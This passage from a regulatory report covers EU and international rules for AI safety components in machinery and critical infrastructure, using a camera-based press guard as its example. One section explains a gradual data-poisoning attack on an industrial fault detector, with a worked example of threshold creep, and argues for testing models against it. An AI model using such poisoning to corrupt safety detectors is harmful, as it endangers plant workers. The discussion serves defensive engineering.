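The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for the design of control systems, and several of them affect the guard directly:

- The control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks call for it.
- Errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any change to its software.
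- A log must show which versions of the safety software anyone has uploaded since the sale. It must cover five years after each upload.
- Self-evolving systems designed to work with some autonomy must also record data about their safety decisions, which must remain available for a year.

The manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse as well as attacks. For example, a worker who discovers that the network overlooks a certain striped glove might wear it to avoid interruptions.

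Retraining can shift legal responsibility. Suppose a factory retrains the guard on pictures of its own gloves, a change the manufacturer did not plan for. If this increases a risk so much that the press needs additional protective devices, the change counts as a substantial modification, and the factory must carry out a new conformity assessment.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act of 2024 originally covered AI in machinery directly. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and requires third-party assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with a backup.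 Where appropriate, the system must also have measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy or robustness.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that these include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and a new article on testing in real-world conditions. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is not among them.

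The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's other technical requirements, as well as its rules on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until they apply, for up to 18 months, the guard's maker can sell it under the Machinery Regulation without meeting them.

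KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The legislators justify it by citing the overlap between the two laws and the special nature of the machinery sector.

The amendment also redefines "safety component" to cover AI systems that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

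The press guard is clearly a safety component. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would be harder to classify if it were installed in a European plant. Its purpose is to save steam, and whether its failure would endanger anyone depends on the interlocks. The amended definition does not specify whether to judge the model with or without them, whereas the Japanese guidelines expressly give credit for external safety mechanisms.

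Machinery law also covers only some of the equipment in a chemical plant. The EU laws on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain on the list of laws whose products are directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules. A learned safety component for a reactor vessel could therefore fall directly under Article 15 of the Act from 2 August 2028.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to safety components used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which the Act lists separately. A recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The rules would therefore cover a model that monitors water pressure to protect people, but would not normally cover an intrusion detector at a water plant.

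Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining counts as such a change.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

If the press guard can connect to a network or another device, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will also apply. It covers most hardware and software with such a connection sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also keep a list of the software components in each product.

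When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

A factory that builds a guard for its own use must follow the Machinery Regulation, because that law treats it as a manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to the guard, because the Act covers only products supplied on the market.

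The 2026 amendment copies a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements is deemed to meet those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. Since Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, the Commission will have to decide whether to include a similar rule in the new machinery requirements.

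| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components in water and energy supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 (at the latest for machinery) | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in products such as pressure equipment; new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

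### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial control systems. An engineer first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, linked by controlled connections called conduits. The press guard's camera, computer and stop relay could form one zone, the factory's production network a second and the manufacturer's update server a third. A conduit from the update server might carry only signed files, and only during planned maintenance.

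The engineer then chooses a target security level for each zone and conduit according to the kind of attacker it has to withstand:

| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

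Higher levels require stricter controls, for instance on who can log in, which data may cross a conduit and how the equipment checks its software for tampering. Engineers cannot convert the level into a SIL because it is not a probability of failure.

The main technical parts of the series, published between 2013 and 2020, set no requirements for training data or for the robustness of a learned model. They require equipment to validate its inputs, but only by checking that the data have the right form and lie within permitted limits. A picture of a striped glove passes this check, so the guard could fail to detect the hand even in a zone at level 3.

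### A poisoned fault detector

Ndiaye, Kirdan and Waedt (2024), in *Cybersecurity Testing for Industry 4.0*, studied how to secure machine learning in industrial and nuclear control systems in the context of IEC 62443. They demonstrated a targeted, gradual poisoning attack on a fault detector, using a simulator of water treatment and distribution. The attack altered features, the input quantities from which the detector learns. They used explainability metrics to show its effect on the detector's robustness and performance.

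A simple detector illustrates why gradual changes are dangerous. Suppose it raises an alarm when a tank's level is 20 centimetres above the highest level in last month's records. The level normally peaks at 2.0 metres, so the threshold is 2.2. An intruder with access to the records adds 5 centimetres to the peak in the first month, 10 in the second and so on. Each false value is below the current threshold. After 11 months the threshold has reached 2.75 metres. If the tank overflows at 2.7, the detector can no longer warn of an overflow before it happens.

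Once an intruder can edit the records, neither the conduit controls nor a signature on the finished model will reveal the problem, so someone has to test the model itself.

IEC 62443 is a natural place for this because Part 4-1, on secure product development, already requires security testing. Developers could retrain the detector on deliberately altered records and count how many known faults it then misses. The SWaT experiments with contaminated training data showed that a small amount of false data can be enough for such a test. Developers should include the first version of the detector in their comparisons, because a comparison with last month's version would show only a small change.

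The study by Ndiaye and colleagues is a proof of concept on a simulator, so it does not show how easily an intruder could poison a detector in a working plant. It does support their case for testing models throughout development.

### The agencies' advice to plant owners

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. BP, Cisco and several industrial-security companies contributed to the guidance.

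The agencies hold people responsible for functional safety, even where AI is involved. If a model only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest that staff handle them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI is updating the control logic, a person should be able to intervene at points created by safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state.

This works for a slow chemical process but not for the press guard, because nobody could review the guard's decision in time. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second, and the guard and press together need a quarter of a second to react and stop, the hand travels 50 centimetres before the press stops. People can still oversee the guard by testing it each day, reading its logs and deciding when to take it out of service.

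The agencies recommend that, as a fail-safe, plants return to conventional automation or manual control when the model's outputs fall below set performance or safety thresholds. Plans for emergencies and cyber incidents should explain how to bypass or replace the model. Manual control requires skilled operators, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode their skills.

A performance threshold is useful only if the plant can measure performance while the model runs. A press can stop automatically when the camera loses power, but a network that wrongly classifies the opening as empty gives no sign of failure, so detecting the mistake requires another sensor.

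The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their main reason is that these models can invent plausible but false information. They see language models being used mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A language model that explains alarms to an operator makes no safety decision itself, but the concern about false information still applies if the operator acts on its explanation.

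The guidance favors systems that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI permanent access to that network, which limits new routes for attackers. Owners should ask suppliers where AI is built into their products, whether it works without a constant internet connection and how to switch it off. Suppliers that find signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately should tell owners.

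Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with functional safety. CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new plant data, but every update requires repeating proofs and tests. They also expect that, as operators gain experience, anomaly detection can replace fixed set points as a software safety threshold. The false-alarm rates in the SWaT studies give little support for making this change soon.

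The European Union has instructed the Commission to issue guidance by August 2027 on how companies can apply the AI Act together with product laws, such as the one on pressure equipment. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale must follow by September 2027.

### What the maker can prove

The maker of the press guard can meet some of the legal duties with ordinary engineering, by signing updates, logging software versions, protecting the model file and publishing the accuracy it measured. Showing that the network is accurate and robust enough to protect a hand is much harder.

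Suppose the risk assessment allows one dangerous miss in a million hours, and a hand enters the press ten times an hour. The network may then miss at most one hand in ten million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the maker would need about 30 million independent and realistic trials without a miss. At one trial every five seconds, day and night, this would take almost five years.

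Misses that last several frames are another problem. If the camera takes 30 frames a second and the network fails to detect the hand for three more frames, the press stops a tenth of a second later and the hand travels another 20 centimetres. Accuracy on single frames does not show how often such misses occur.

To test robustness, the maker could attack the network with simulated gloves, shadows and dirt on the lens. Proving robustness would be much harder, because a new glove may change thousands of pixels at once.

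The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in control logic not cause hazards. Read literally, this would demand more than anyone can prove about such a network. Where the state of the art does not allow a product to meet an objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. Assessors have little guidance for judging whether a learned safety function comes close enough.

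Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. Legislators gave delays in these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise says the extra time is meant to give companies standards and guidelines before the duties begin. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from an Austrian supplier of machine-safety software, reports that a separate request for standards on AI in machinery is planned. Until those standards exist, machinery makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new AI requirements.

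CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety requirements of industrial control. They recommend three AI security documents from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, but tell owners to check whether each one fits their plant.

The 2026 amendment lets member states allow manufacturers to collect evidence by testing high-risk AI for machinery in real-world conditions before it goes on sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The press guard's network could run beside a certified light barrier that still controls the press, and every hand that the barrier detected but the network missed would count as a failure of the network.
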